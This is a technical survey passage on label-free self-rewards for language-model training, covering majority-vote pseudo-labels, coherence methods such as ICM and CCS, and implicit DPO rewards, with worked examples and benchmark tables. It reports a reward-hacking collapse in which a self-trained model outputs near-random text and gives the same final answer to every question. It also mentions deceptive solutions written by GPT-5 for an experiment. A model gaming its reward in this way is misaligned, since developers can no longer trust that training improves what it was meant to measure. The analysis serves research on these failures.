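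CoVo, which Zhang, Yao and colleagues proposed in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025), also uses the steps that lead to the answer. In the formula that He and colleagues give, each sample gets a consistency score and a volatility score based on its intermediate reasoning. These scores set the length and direction of a vector, respectively, and the method averages the vectors of all samples with the same final answer. The reward is the length of the average vector plus a separate bonus. Two samples with the same answer, consistency 0.8 and equal volatility earn 0.8 before the bonus. If their volatilities differ by 1 radian, the vectors partly cancel and this drops to 0.70. Because the formula averages, the number of samples that give an answer has no direct effect on the reward, so a single wrong sample with steady reasoning could outscore three correct ones with uneven reasoning.

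### What a vote assumes

Majority voting helps only if the correct answer is the most common one, but that answer doesn't need more than half the votes. The answer 24 would win with 20% of the samples if every wrong answer had less than that. The model doesn't need to be able to recognise a correct answer, because it is never used to judge answers. Unrelated slips lose the vote because they produce many different wrong answers, but a misunderstanding shared by many samples, such as reading "4 dollars for 3" as the price of one pen, can win because it produces the same wrong answer each time.

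With few samples, the majority vote can miss the model's most probable answer. Suppose the correct answer is 24, and the model answers 24 with probability 0.6 and 72 with probability 0.4. With five samples, 72 wins the vote about 32% of the time, and with 65 samples about 5%. If the model instead gives 72 the higher probability, more samples make the wrong label more likely to win. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that there is no formal framework for predicting when these pseudo-labels are reliable. Its method adjusts its robustness to label errors for each prompt, using the observed reliability of the vote as a proxy for sampling error. This may help when the vote is close, but a large majority can also be wrong.

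A program must also tell whether two answers agree. This is easy for numbers, once the program treats "24" and "$24.00" as the same. But two correct pieces of code or two good essays rarely match, and He and colleagues note that many general tasks offer no suitable criterion for a vote. Grouping answers by meaning makes the reward usable on more tasks, but the reward then also depends on how well the grouping works.

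### Fine-tuning on the winning solutions

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced majority voting over sampled solutions to answer questions, and suggested that the winning solutions could serve as training data. In *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (2022), Huang, Gu and colleagues tried this with PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter model. They sampled 32 solutions to each training question and kept every solution that reached the most common answer, without checking it against the true answer. Applied to the pen samples, this method would keep A, B and E.

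The method set no minimum number of votes, but answers that won with fewer votes contributed fewer solutions and so had less influence on training. This was useful because, on the GSM8K training questions, answers that won with more votes were more likely to be correct.

After fine-tuning, a single solution was correct on 73.5% of GSM8K test questions, up from 56.5%. The original model had reached 74.4% only by voting over many sampled solutions. Huang, Block and colleagues, who developed the theory of sharpening, cite this experiment as evidence for it. The result fits their account well, since training made a single attempt almost as accurate as the original model's vote. Single-solution accuracy also rose by 3 to 7 points on the other five benchmarks. When the training data contained only the final answers, GSM8K accuracy reached 61.6%, so most of the gain came from training on the solutions.

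Training also shrank the generation-verification gap, which is the accuracy a model gains by filtering its answers, in this case by voting. On GSM8K, voting was 17.9 points more accurate than a single solution before training. Afterwards it was 8.6 points more accurate (82.1% compared with 73.5%), so a second round of training would have had less to learn from.

UL2, a smaller and weaker public model, gained much less. Its single-solution accuracy on GSM8K rose only from 5.4% to 6.1%, and its accuracy on one test of logical inference fell slightly. Huang, Gu and colleagues attribute this to the model's size. Before self-training, UL2 reached only 6.4% on GSM8K even with voting, so most of its pseudo-labels on similar training questions were probably wrong.

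### Training on the test questions

In 2025, two groups began using the vote as a reward for reinforcement learning at about the same time. Both methods take a new vote on each batch of samples from the policy, so the pseudo-labels change as the policy changes.

In *TTRL* (test-time reinforcement learning), Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models on a benchmark's questions without the answers, then tested them on the same questions. They sampled 64 answers per question for the vote and used 32 of them for the GRPO update. The table shows accuracy in percent before and after training.

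| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

The gains on mathematics are large, although the 27-point gain on AIME 2024 is only about eight problems. Models other than Qwen also improved. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one benchmark also improved its results on the others, which suggests that the model did more than memorise its own answers. The vote worked about equally well with two other reinforcement-learning algorithms.

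Some of the improvement probably came from learning to finish an answer. In a separate experiment, Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on each of the five difficulty levels of MATH500. Before training, the model solved 25.9% of the easiest problems but 36.3% of those at the middle level. A lack of mathematical ability is hard to reconcile with that difference. The model's answers to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, and the limit was 3,072. After training, they averaged 624 tokens and 71.2% were correct. On the hardest level, accuracy rose only from 22.3% to 39.2%. Zuo and colleagues take the smaller gain as a sign that the model didn't know enough to learn from harder questions.

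The trained models could also do better than the original votes. On AMC, the 1.5B model's average accuracy after training was more than 20 points higher than the untrained model's accuracy when voting over 16 samples. On MATH500, the accuracy curve of Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed close to that of a run trained on the true answers to the same questions.

### Correct rewards from wrong labels

On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's initial votes were right on only 37% of questions, yet 92% of the individual rewards matched those the true answers would have given. A wrong answer correctly gets 0 whenever it differs from the pseudo-label, even if the pseudo-label is also wrong. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". The base model's answers were so scattered that the most common one made up only 16.6% of the samples, so most wrong answers got the right reward.

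But the 92% figure overstates the quality of the signal. Suppose the correct answer is 24, and ten samples contain 72 twice, 24 once and seven other wrong answers, all different. The pseudo-label is 72, and seven of the ten rewards are correct. GRPO then gives the two samples with 72 an advantage of +2 and the other eight, including the correct one, −0.5, so it reinforces only a wrong answer. In general, if the most common answer has a share p of the samples, each sample with that answer gets an advantage of √((1 − p)/p), so it is reinforced more strongly when the vote is more scattered.

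The lucky hits may not be needed to explain most of the result. The model's final accuracy on AIME 2024 was 40.2%, only slightly above the 37% it would have reached by adopting its initial votes. Some further learning probably took place, because Zuo and colleagues report that the trained model beat the original model's vote by a considerable margin on every benchmark in a separate evaluation. That comparison used 64 samples per question instead of their usual greedy decoding.

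Errors are also less likely to be scattered on multiple-choice tests. With four options, one option always gets at least a quarter of the votes, and a wrong answer often matches a wrong pseudo-label. This may be one reason the gains on GPQA were small.

### How agreement reinforces itself

The formula for the KL-regularized optimum shows what repeated voting does to the policy. With a voting reward, the factor exp(r/β) is exp(1/β) for every solution that reaches the winning answer and 1 for every other solution. If the winner has probability p before the update, its new probability is

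p_new = p · exp(1/β) / (p · exp(1/β) + 1 − p)

Dividing this by 1 − p_new gives the new odds:

p_new / (1 − p_new) = exp(1/β) · p / (1 − p)

Each exact update therefore multiplies the winner's odds by exp(1/β). With β = 1, the factor is about 2.72, and if each round uses the current policy as its reference, a winner that starts with probability 0.50 rises to 0.73, 0.88 and 0.95 in three rounds. If every round used the base model as its reference and the winner stayed the same, the probability would stop at 0.73.

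The most common answer earns the reward whether or not it is correct. Suppose the model answers 72 with probability 0.40, 24 with probability 0.35 and 54 with probability 0.25, and the correct answer is 24. Three exact updates raise the probability of 72 to 0.93, while that of 24 falls to 0.21, then 0.10, then 0.04. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same feedback, in which a popular wrong answer earns the reward and gains votes in later rounds. It proposes checking answers with a tool, which goes beyond a self-reward because it adds outside evidence.

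One advantage over log-probability is that the update multiplies the probability of every winning solution by the same factor, so it doesn't favor one wording of 24 over another. In the limit, the policy gives only the winning answer but keeps the base model's relative probabilities for the different ways of reaching it.

He and colleagues state this limit as a theorem. It says that if the winner never changes and each update raises its probability, that probability approaches 1 geometrically, with the remaining distance shrinking by a factor of exp(−1/β) per step. The theorem is about single gradient steps, but the proof in the appendix gives this rate only when every update reaches the exact optimum. For ordinary steps, it assumes that each one covers at least a fraction η of the distance to the optimum, and gets the slower factor

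1 − η · (1 − exp(−1/β))

With β = 1 and η = 1, the remaining distance shrinks by 63% per step. With η = 0.01, it shrinks by about 0.6% per step and takes about 110 steps to halve. The appendix assumes that η is positive without deriving it. This assumption is stronger than the theorem's condition, since a probability can keep rising in ever smaller steps without approaching 1.

He et al. checked these assumptions by training on four MATH500 problems, one at a time, with 1,024 samples per step. On each problem, the same answer led throughout training. Its probability rose from 6.6–15.1% at the first step to 98.5–99.8% after 50 steps.

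The experiment can't show what happens when a model trains on many problems at once. The updates for different questions change the same parameters, so learning on one question can change the vote on another. This can help. If the winning answer to every question had stayed the same, the models of Zuo and colleagues could not have beaten their initial votes by 20 points, apart from the effect of noise in those votes. It can also be harmful, and the worst failure in practice goes further than the theorem predicts.

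### The same answer to every question

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the voting reward on larger sets of mathematics problems, using 16 prompts per step and 32 samples per prompt. They compared it with a model trained on the true answers. The test score was the average accuracy on separate problems from AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC.

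On 12,000 MATH problems and on 919 older AIME problems, voting roughly doubled the base model's accuracy and matched the best results of training on true answers. On DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, accuracy rose just as quickly at first, peaked after 400 to 600 steps at about 75% of the final level reached by training on true answers, and then fell sharply. The same thing happened on MATH after more than two passes through the data.

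The reward jumped just as accuracy collapsed, and the policy moved far from the base model. When Shafayat and colleagues inspected the outputs, they found almost random text followed by the same final answer, nearly regardless of the question. This is a clear case of reward hacking, raising the reward without improving what it was meant to measure. If a policy answers 24 to every question, its sampled answers always agree, so it gets the highest possible reward. The theorem doesn't predict this, because it describes a policy that converges, for each question, to the answer that was initially most common.

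When Shafayat and colleagues trained on the questions of AIME 2024 itself, the model did not collapse. They suggest that the small number of questions prevents collapse. Once all samples for a question agree, they get the same reward and their advantages are zero, so the question no longer changes the policy. With 30 questions, the model soon reaches this point on nearly all of them, whereas a large dataset keeps supplying questions on which the samples still disagree. A later study by He and colleagues also found that small training sets avoided collapse and large ones didn't. But the benefit of this test-time training was limited when Shafayat and colleagues compared the trained model's majority votes with the original model's. The large gains in the TTRL table are for single answers, and the original model could have achieved part of them by voting.

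### Keeping the vote tied to the question

The simplest protection is to stop training early. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on all the test sets, and a validation set of 1% of DAPO was enough to find a good stopping point. This requires correct answers to about 174 problems, so the method is no longer entirely label-free.

Shafayat and colleagues also took all the votes once, from the base model, and kept them as fixed labels. Training became much more stable, and accuracy was comparable to that with new votes. Fixed labels remove the incentive to answer 24 to everything, since that answer earns a reward only on questions where the base model had voted for 24. However, they can't correct a wrong vote, and they don't protect against every kind of overtraining, as He and colleagues' earlier test with 1,024 updates on fixed votes shows.

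Zuo and colleagues claim that new votes help because the labels improve along with the model. They observed that votes became more accurate during training, but they didn't report a comparison with fixed votes. When Shafayat and colleagues compared new and fixed votes, updating the labels brought little benefit and made training less stable.

Their third remedy was to train only on the easiest third of DAPO's problems, selected either by the base model's accuracy, which requires true answers, or by the most common answer's share of the vote, which doesn't. With either selection, the model kept improving for three passes through the data and reached about the same accuracy as ground-truth training on all of DAPO. The three passes took nearly 1,100 steps, about twice as many as the model could train on the full dataset before its accuracy began to fall.

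## Rewards for coherence across questions and wordings

A majority vote compares answers to a single question, so it can't detect a misreading that most samples share. Other signals test whether a model's judgments are consistent across different inputs. For example, "18 pens cost 24 dollars" and "18 pens cost 72 dollars" can't both be true, so a model that labels both true has mislabeled at least one. A coherence check rules out that pair of labels but can't determine which statement is true.

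Even with more statements, consistency alone can't identify the correct labels. A model that labels "each pen costs 4 dollars" as true can give consistent prices for any number of pens, even if that price is wrong. The methods below mostly rely on the pretrained model to select among consistent sets of labels.

### Internal Coherence Maximization

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which labels a whole set of statements as true or false without human labels. The score of a labelled set D is

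U(D) = α · Σ_i log P(y_i | x_i, all the other labelled statements) − I(D)

Here x_i is a statement and y_i is its label. The sum is called mutual predictability. Each term uses the probability that the model gives to y_i when all the other labelled statements are in the prompt. I(D) is the number of contradictions, and α sets the balance between mutual predictability and I(D).

Suppose the set also contains "6 pens cost 8 dollars" and "6 pens cost 24 dollars". Here are three ways to label the four statements, with invented probabilities.

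| Statements labelled true | Probability of each label given the other three | Mutual predictability |
|---|---|---|
| 18 pens for 24, 6 pens for 8 | 0.9 | −0.42 |
| 18 pens for 72, 6 pens for 24 | 0.8 | −0.89 |
| 18 pens for 24, 6 pens for 24 | 0.4 | −3.67 |

None of the three sets of labels gives two prices for the same number of pens, so I(D) is zero for all three. The third scores badly because its labels follow no single rule. The second consistently follows the wrong rule, and it scores lower than the first only because this model predicts labels that follow the right rule slightly more easily.

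A set in which every label is the same is also easy to predict, and the penalty for contradictions is supposed to prevent this. For mathematics and factual questions, the rule is that two different answers to a question can't both be true. As stated, that rule excludes labelling everything true but not labelling everything false. For comparisons of two responses, Wen and colleagues' worked example requires opposite labels for "A is better than B" and "B is better than A", which excludes both uniform labellings.

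The penalty is also small. At the usual starting value of α = 50, one contradictory pair lowers the score as much as a drop of 0.04 in the sum of log-probabilities. Wen and colleagues found that maximizing the score alone left many contradictions, so their search repairs them directly. It starts with about eight random labels and then repeats four steps.

1. Pick a statement, with or without a label, favouring unlabelled ones that are logically related to labelled ones.
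2. Give it the label that the model finds most probable given all the other labels.
3. If this creates a contradiction, try every consistent pair of labels for the two statements and keep the pair with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if the score has risen. If the score has fallen by Δ, keep the change with probability exp(−Δ/T), where T shrinks as the search goes on.

Accepting some losses lets the search escape a poor labelling. It accepts a 5-point loss 61% of the time at the start, but only about 1% of the time after 2,500 steps. Each statement needs two to four steps on average.

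ICM scores a set of labels, so it isn't a reward for an individual answer. Developers can fine-tune the model on the labels to make it a better classifier, or use them to train a reward model.

### How the labels compare with human ones

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on three tasks. The model had to judge whether a GSM8K solution is correct, whether an answer in TruthfulQA (a test built around common misconceptions) is true, and which of two responses in the Alpaca dataset is more helpful and harmless. They used Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters for GSM8K and with 70 billion for the other two. The table gives accuracy in percent.

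| Task | Untrained model | Trained on ICM labels | Trained on reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K solutions | 48 | 77.0 | 78.1 (correct labels) |
| TruthfulQA | 60 | 90.9 | 92.0 (correct labels) |
| Alpaca | 50 | 68.0 | 65.5 (human labels) |

ICM came within about a point of training on correct labels. On Alpaca it did better than training on human labels, but those labels were noisy because each came from one annotator, while the test used the majority vote of four annotators.

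Another task was to tell which of two blog posts a man had written. Five human annotators averaged about 60% accuracy, while the model trained on ICM labels reached 79.7%, close to the 80.5% achieved by training on correct labels. The method is meant for cases like this, where the model has an ability that its human supervisors lack.

Wen and colleagues made label sets with the same accuracy as ICM's but with random errors, and these gave substantially worse results. This suggests that ICM's performance isn't simply due to pretrained models tolerating a few wrong labels. The researchers suspect that ICM's labels fit the model's own understanding of the task better. If so, the remaining errors are systematic, and training would reinforce them.

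Starting the search from entirely wrong labels reduced performance on TruthfulQA only moderately. Removing the contradiction rule also did little harm on TruthfulQA, but on Alpaca it made the search almost always end with the same label on every example.

### A reward model and an assistant

Production examples are long, and thousands of them don't fit in one prompt, so Wen and colleagues used fine-tuning instead of prompting. They split the data into parts and relabeled each part with a model trained on the others. Where labels conflicted, they followed the most confident prediction.

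With this version, they labelled 5,000 pairs of responses using Anthropic's pretrained Claude 4 Sonnet and trained a reward model on the labels. They used this reward model to train an assistant for 250,000 episodes of reinforcement learning. They trained a second assistant with a reward model based on Anthropic's production-grade human labels. The two assistants scored about the same on average, though the unsupervised one did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. The scores came from the reward model for Claude 4 Opus, so they are weaker evidence than human ratings or tests with known answers would be.

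The reward models themselves compared less well. On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher, the unsupervised Sonnet model averaged 79%. It beat a model trained on 512 human labels by 6% but did worse than one trained on 5,000. On two difficult parts of the benchmark, most of the reward models scored near chance, while the Sonnet model trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66%. With the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku, ICM did slightly better than training on human labels, even with 5,000 of them. On hard cases, the stronger model evidently learned something from human labels that coherence alone didn't supply.

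### Coherent features that are not the truth

An earlier method looked for coherence inside the network. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, used hidden activations, the numbers that a model computes between its input and its output. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), writes each question twice, once answered "Yes" and once answered "No". It subtracts the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and likewise for "No", to remove the effect of the word itself. A probe, here a weighted sum of the activations squeezed to between 0 and 1, then gives each text a probability of being true. For the probabilities p⁺ ("Yes") and p⁻ ("No"), the probe's training minimizes

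[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The squared difference is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The minimum term penalises hedging, since otherwise a probe that always gave 0.5 would have zero loss. If p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. Swapping the two probabilities leaves the loss unchanged, so CCS can sort answers into two groups but can't identify which group is true. Burns and colleagues reported results for whichever way of labelling the groups was more accurate.

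Averaged over ten datasets and five models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct labels. Adding wrong answers to the prompt cut one model's own accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. As published, CCS elicits labels without changing the model's weights, and a developer would need a further step to turn it into a training reward.

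The motivation for CCS was that few features besides truth would satisfy the loss. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy it. For example, a probe could output p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 when the question has an even number of words, and p⁺ = 0 and p⁻ = 1 otherwise. The probabilities add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the loss is zero. The proof shows that such a function can exist, but not that training would find it or that a probe as simple as the one used in CCS could express it.

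They added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts about film reviews. CCS's accuracy at its intended task, separating positive reviews from negative ones, fell to chance, and in many runs the probe separated the two words perfectly. When the prompt instead included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion rather than the review's sentiment. (They may only have detected whether the sentiment word in the answer matched hers.) *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes the hidden assumption that knowledge is the most salient feature left after the yes-or-no wording has been removed.

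Farquhar and colleagues expect later methods to have the same weakness, because a language model also represents other people's beliefs, which can be just as coherent. Wen and colleagues argue that mutual predictability addresses this objection, and ICM beat CCS by 10 to 28 points on their three benchmarks. But better accuracy on ordinary data doesn't show that ICM would ignore a distraction such as the word "Banana". Labels based on that word would also be highly predictable, since a model can learn such a rule from a few examples.

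Wen and colleagues also tested ICM on a case where they expected it to fail. They built pairs of poems in which the preferred poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, and asked the model only which poem was better. ICM did no better than random guessing, because the model's idea of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun. For ICM to work, the model must already represent the intended concept and apply it consistently, and that concept must be more prominent than any other that fits the same data. Arithmetic and well-known facts probably meet these conditions, but a company's own rules about what an assistant should refuse may not. Wen and colleagues say that people would still need to check how a model interprets such rules.

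### Rewordings and reconstruction

Coherence can also serve as a reward for individual answers. Co-Reward, called Co-rewarding-I in *Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), combines coherence with majority voting. The policy answers a question and a rewording of it eight times each. The most common answer to each version becomes the pseudo-label for the other. A separate model, Qwen3-32B, writes the rewordings, so the method isn't entirely self-contained.

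A misreading caused by one wording may disappear in another, so the reward pushes each version of a question towards the other version's majority answer, whether or not that answer is right. Suppose five of eight answers to the original pen question are 72 and three are 24, the correct answer, while a clearer wording gives 24 six times and 72 twice. The original is trained towards 24, which plain voting wouldn't have done, but the clearer version is trained towards 72. With GRPO, each of the clearer version's two wrong answers gets an advantage of +1.73, more than the +1.29 for each correct answer to the original.

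Zhang and colleagues compared Co-Reward with plain voting by training Qwen3-8B-Base on the MATH problems. They also ran plain voting on the original and reworded questions together, which separates the effect of exchanging labels from that of having more questions.

| Benchmark | Voting, original questions | Voting, both versions | Co-Reward | Ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 79.8 | 80.2 | 81.2 | 82.6 |
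| GSM8K | 89.8 | 93.5 | 93.7 | 87.3 |
| AMC | 49.1 | 49.7 | 51.2 | 54.2 |
| AIME 2024 | 15.8 | 15.6 | 15.1 | 17.2 |

Nearly all the gain on GSM8K came from adding the reworded questions. Exchanging the labels added about a point on MATH500 and AMC.

Training was stable on MATH but still collapsed on a set of about 14,000 DAPO problems. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because MATH questions allow more varied rewordings. Exchanging votes still rewards a policy that gives every question the same answer. Training stayed stable on both datasets when the votes came from a slowly updated copy of the policy.

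DuPO instead rewards an output if the model can reconstruct the input, or a missing part of it, from that output. In the pen example, the model could receive the price, 4 dollars for 3 pens, and the answer, 24 dollars, and have to recover the number of pens, 18. This test can catch a slip in the calculation, but not a misreading that the model applies in both directions. A model that thinks each pen costs 4 dollars gets the wrong answer, 72 dollars, but still recovers 18 pens when it divides by 4.

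### Theories of coherence

Two recent theories try to explain why training for coherence should help. Mohri and colleagues published the first in 2025, and *Distributional Alignment Games for Answer-Level Fine-Tuning* (2026) summarises it. Mohri and colleagues call a policy coherent if it gives the same distribution of answers to a prompt and its paraphrase. They prove that if the optimal policy is coherent, moving an incoherent model to the nearest coherent policy brings it strictly closer to the optimal one.

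A model can move closer to a perfect policy without becoming more accurate on average. Suppose the correct answer is 24, and the model gives it with probability 0.3 under one wording and 0.7 under the other, and otherwise answers 72. If a KL divergence measures the distance, the nearest coherent policy gives 24 a probability of 0.5 under both wordings. The total divergence from a perfect policy falls from 1.56 to 1.39, but average accuracy is still 50%. The theorem holds for any coherent target, correct or not, and the divergence from a policy that always answers 72 falls by the same amount.

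*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) defines coherence as the log-probability of a whole list of answers to different questions, with each answer predicted from the ones before it. The answer this favours can differ from the one that would win a vote on a single question. Suppose a model assigns these joint probabilities to pairs of answers to the questions about 18 pens and 6 pens.

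| 18 pens | 6 pens | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 8 | 0.40 |
| 72 | 24 | 0.25 |
| 72 | 18 | 0.25 |
| 54 | 24 | 0.10 |

For the question about 18 pens alone, the most probable answer is 72, with a total probability of 0.50. But the most coherent pair of answers is 24 and 8, because the probability of 72 is split between two different answers to the other question. ICM's score is similar, but it is based on predicting each label from all the others, so the theory doesn't cover it exactly.

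More coherent lists take fewer bits to describe, and Qiu and colleagues use this to limit overfitting. If N questions have known answers and the model's full list of answers takes B bits to describe, then with probability 1 − δ the gap between its accuracy on those N and on all the questions is at most

√((2B + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N)

With 1,000 known answers, a list of 100 bits and δ = 0.05, the gap is at most 32 percentage points. With a list of 1,000 bits, the limit exceeds 100 points and is uninformative. The guarantee also needs known answers, so it doesn't apply directly to training without labels.

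Qiu and colleagues' main theorem shows that a particular lower bound on accuracy is highest when the model used to measure description length is as close as possible to the process that generates the correct answers. They argue that a pretrained model is the best approximation available. The theorem applies only to the worst outcomes (extremely small δ), and they say it doesn't prove that coherence beats other methods in practice. The claim most relevant to self-improvement, that optimizing coherence alone can replace training on known answers, is a conjecture supported by a heuristic argument. The theory also assumes that the order of the questions doesn't matter, which is only roughly true of language models.

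One of their experiments shows a weakness of plain log-probability. They asked GPT-5 for both honest solutions and wrong but convincing ones to difficult mathematics problems. A small model, Qwen3-0.6B, assigned higher log-probability to the deceptive solutions. The honest solutions scored higher on a measure of how much more probable related solutions are together than separately. GPT-5 wrote the deceptive solutions on request, so deception by a model trained to deceive might be harder to detect.

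In another experiment, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct answered 100 GSM8K questions and then revised its answers over 40 rounds, with some of its other answers as examples in the prompt. Average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6%, and from about 30% to 40% on 200 separate questions. The runs peaked at 45.9% on average, around round 20, but lost about half of that gain by the end. In preliminary runs that used only the latest answers as examples, the model sometimes collapsed to a narrow set of responses. Qiu and colleagues reduced this collapse by drawing about half of the new answers from the original prompt, which has a similar effect to a KL penalty.

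## Rewards from comparing two versions of the same model

The log-probability of an answer depends on its length and wording as well as its quality. When two versions of a model score the same answer, subtracting one log-probability from the other removes much of what the scores have in common and leaves what changed between the versions. If the change improved the model, the difference can serve as a reward.

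The two versions can be one model before and after a stage of training, or the same weights with two different prompts. For the reward to work, earlier training must have put the desired preference into the weights, or the prompt must be able to bring it out. The preference must also hold for new answers.

### The reward that DPO leaves behind

After DPO has trained a model on preference pairs, developers can use its formula for the reward to score any new answer:

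r(x, y) = β · [log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)]

Here π is the model after DPO and π_ref is the model before it. The term β · log Z(x) drops out, as in DPO.

In the pen example, suppose DPO raised the log-probability of sample A from −25 to −18 and lowered that of C from −5 to −6. With β = 0.1, A scores +0.7 and C scores −0.1. C is still the most probable answer, but it scores lower than A because preference training made it less probable.

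*Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces DICE, a training method based on this score. A DPO-tuned model samples 16 answers to each prompt. The answers with the highest and lowest scores form a preference pair, and DPO then trains the model again on the new pairs. The next round compares the newest model with the one before it. Nobody labels the new answers, but the first DPO stage needs labelled preference pairs. DICE mixes some of those original pairs into later rounds so that the model doesn't forget them.

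If π_0 is the model before DPO and π_1 the model after it, the formula for the KL-regularized optimum shows that training π_1 on its own implicit reward with the same β gives a policy proportional to π_1²/π_0. Apart from a constant that shifts all answers equally, A's log-probability goes from −25 before DPO to −18 after it and −11 after this round, while C's goes from −5 to −6 to −7. After one more round they would be at −4 and −8, making A the more probable answer. DICE only approximates this, because it trains on the order of the answers and not on the size of the gap between them. It still mostly continues the change the first DPO stage made, including any unwanted part.

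### Length bias and the gains from DICE

The raw scores favoured long answers. In the first round, the winners were on average 1,031 characters longer than the losers. Chen and colleagues think this is probably because human annotators prefer longer answers, but the preference data they used was almost balanced in length. The formula suggests another cause. Each token's contribution to log π − log π_ref, averaged over the policy's own samples, is a KL divergence, which can't be negative. Longer samples therefore tend to get more reward, whereas log-probability favours short ones.

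To correct this, DICE subtracts α points per character and chooses the α that brings the average length difference closest to zero. With α = 0.023, the difference fell to −21 characters. The right value depends on the data. If A were 200 characters longer than C, this penalty would lower A's score by 4.6 points relative to C's. A leads by only 0.8 points, so C would win.

The main test was AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4-Turbo compares a model's answers with reference answers that GPT-4-Turbo wrote. The table gives the win rate in percent, corrected for answer length.

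| Training | Zephyr-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Initial DPO only | 12.69 | 18.20 |
| Two more rounds on the original pairs | 4.96 | 21.04 |
| Two rounds with a prompted self-judge | 14.14 | 21.80 |
| One round of DICE | 19.03 | 25.08 |
| Two rounds of DICE | 20.71 | 27.55 |

Chen and colleagues chose β for each method by its performance on AlpacaEval 2, so these figures are probably somewhat too high. Both models also improved on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical questions with a different judge. Zephyr's score rose from 10.17% to 18.45% and Llama-3's from 22.32% to 39.13%.

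Most of the improvement depended on the length penalty. After one round of training on only its own pairs, Zephyr had a win rate of 13.32% without the penalty and 18.88% with it. Doubling the penalty cut the average answer from 2,109 to 876 characters and lowered the win rate to 14.40%. Improvement stopped after three rounds. Chen and colleagues warn that training can collapse if the first DPO stage produced a poor reward.

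On 500 pairs of Zephyr's answers, the implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o's preference 69.8% of the time, compared with 62.4% for a separate reward model trained on the same data. The comparison probably favours the implicit reward, because the pairs came from the dataset that DICE built by picking the answers the implicit reward scored highest and lowest.

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) analyses how training on one answer changes the reward of another. The change depends partly on a term that compares the model's prediction errors on a token from each answer, and this term tends to be larger when the two tokens are the same. A preference learned from one wording of a solution may therefore transfer poorly to a solution in different words.

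### Agreement between successive models

DPO treats every preference pair as certain, even when the two answers are about equally good. Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, use the previous model to estimate how far to trust the current one. Both models rank five sampled answers to each prompt by implicit reward, measured against the initial model. Kendall's τ is the share of answer pairs that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The consistency rate c is the average of (τ + 1)/2 over all prompts, and training minimizes

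c · L(best over worst) + (1 − c) · L(worst over best)

where L is the DPO loss. Suppose the current model ranks three pen samples A, E, D and its predecessor ranks them A, D, E. Two of the three pairs agree, so τ is 1/3 and c is 2/3. The loss is then lowest when the implicit reward of the best answer exceeds that of the worst by log(c/(1 − c)), or about 0.69, whereas ordinary DPO keeps widening the gap. At c = 0.5 the loss favours neither answer, and below that it favours the reverse order.

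CREAM is meant to learn less from doubtful pairs, but it uses one consistency rate for the whole dataset, so a pair on which the two models disagree gets as much weight as one on which they agree.

Before the first round, the researchers fine-tuned the initial model on about 3,400 human-annotated examples, so the first implicit reward measures how those examples changed the model, without using preference labels. They tested Llama-3 and Llama-2 models of about 7 billion parameters on four question-answering benchmarks and GSM8K. The table gives average accuracy in percent after two rounds.

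| Training | Llama-3 | Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 80.24 | 49.35 |
| Implicit reward | 80.71 | 40.08 |
| Implicit reward with a KL penalty | 81.81 | 48.08 |
| CREAM | 83.37 | 50.51 |
| External reward model and task labels | 82.12 | 59.35 |

CREAM kept Llama-2 from collapsing but gained only about one point over fine-tuning, while external rewards gained ten points. Llama-2's own rankings evidently contained little useful information, and measuring agreement can't add any. With Llama-3, CREAM finished ahead of the external rewards, which had reached 83.09% after one round and then declined.

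Agreement is also weak evidence of correctness. If both models rank the solutions ending in 72 first, they agree perfectly and the wrong preference counts as fully reliable. Two nearly identical models will agree as well. In the Llama-3 runs, the consistency rate rose from 0.73 to 0.92 between rounds, which could reflect more reliable rewards or just smaller changes to the model.

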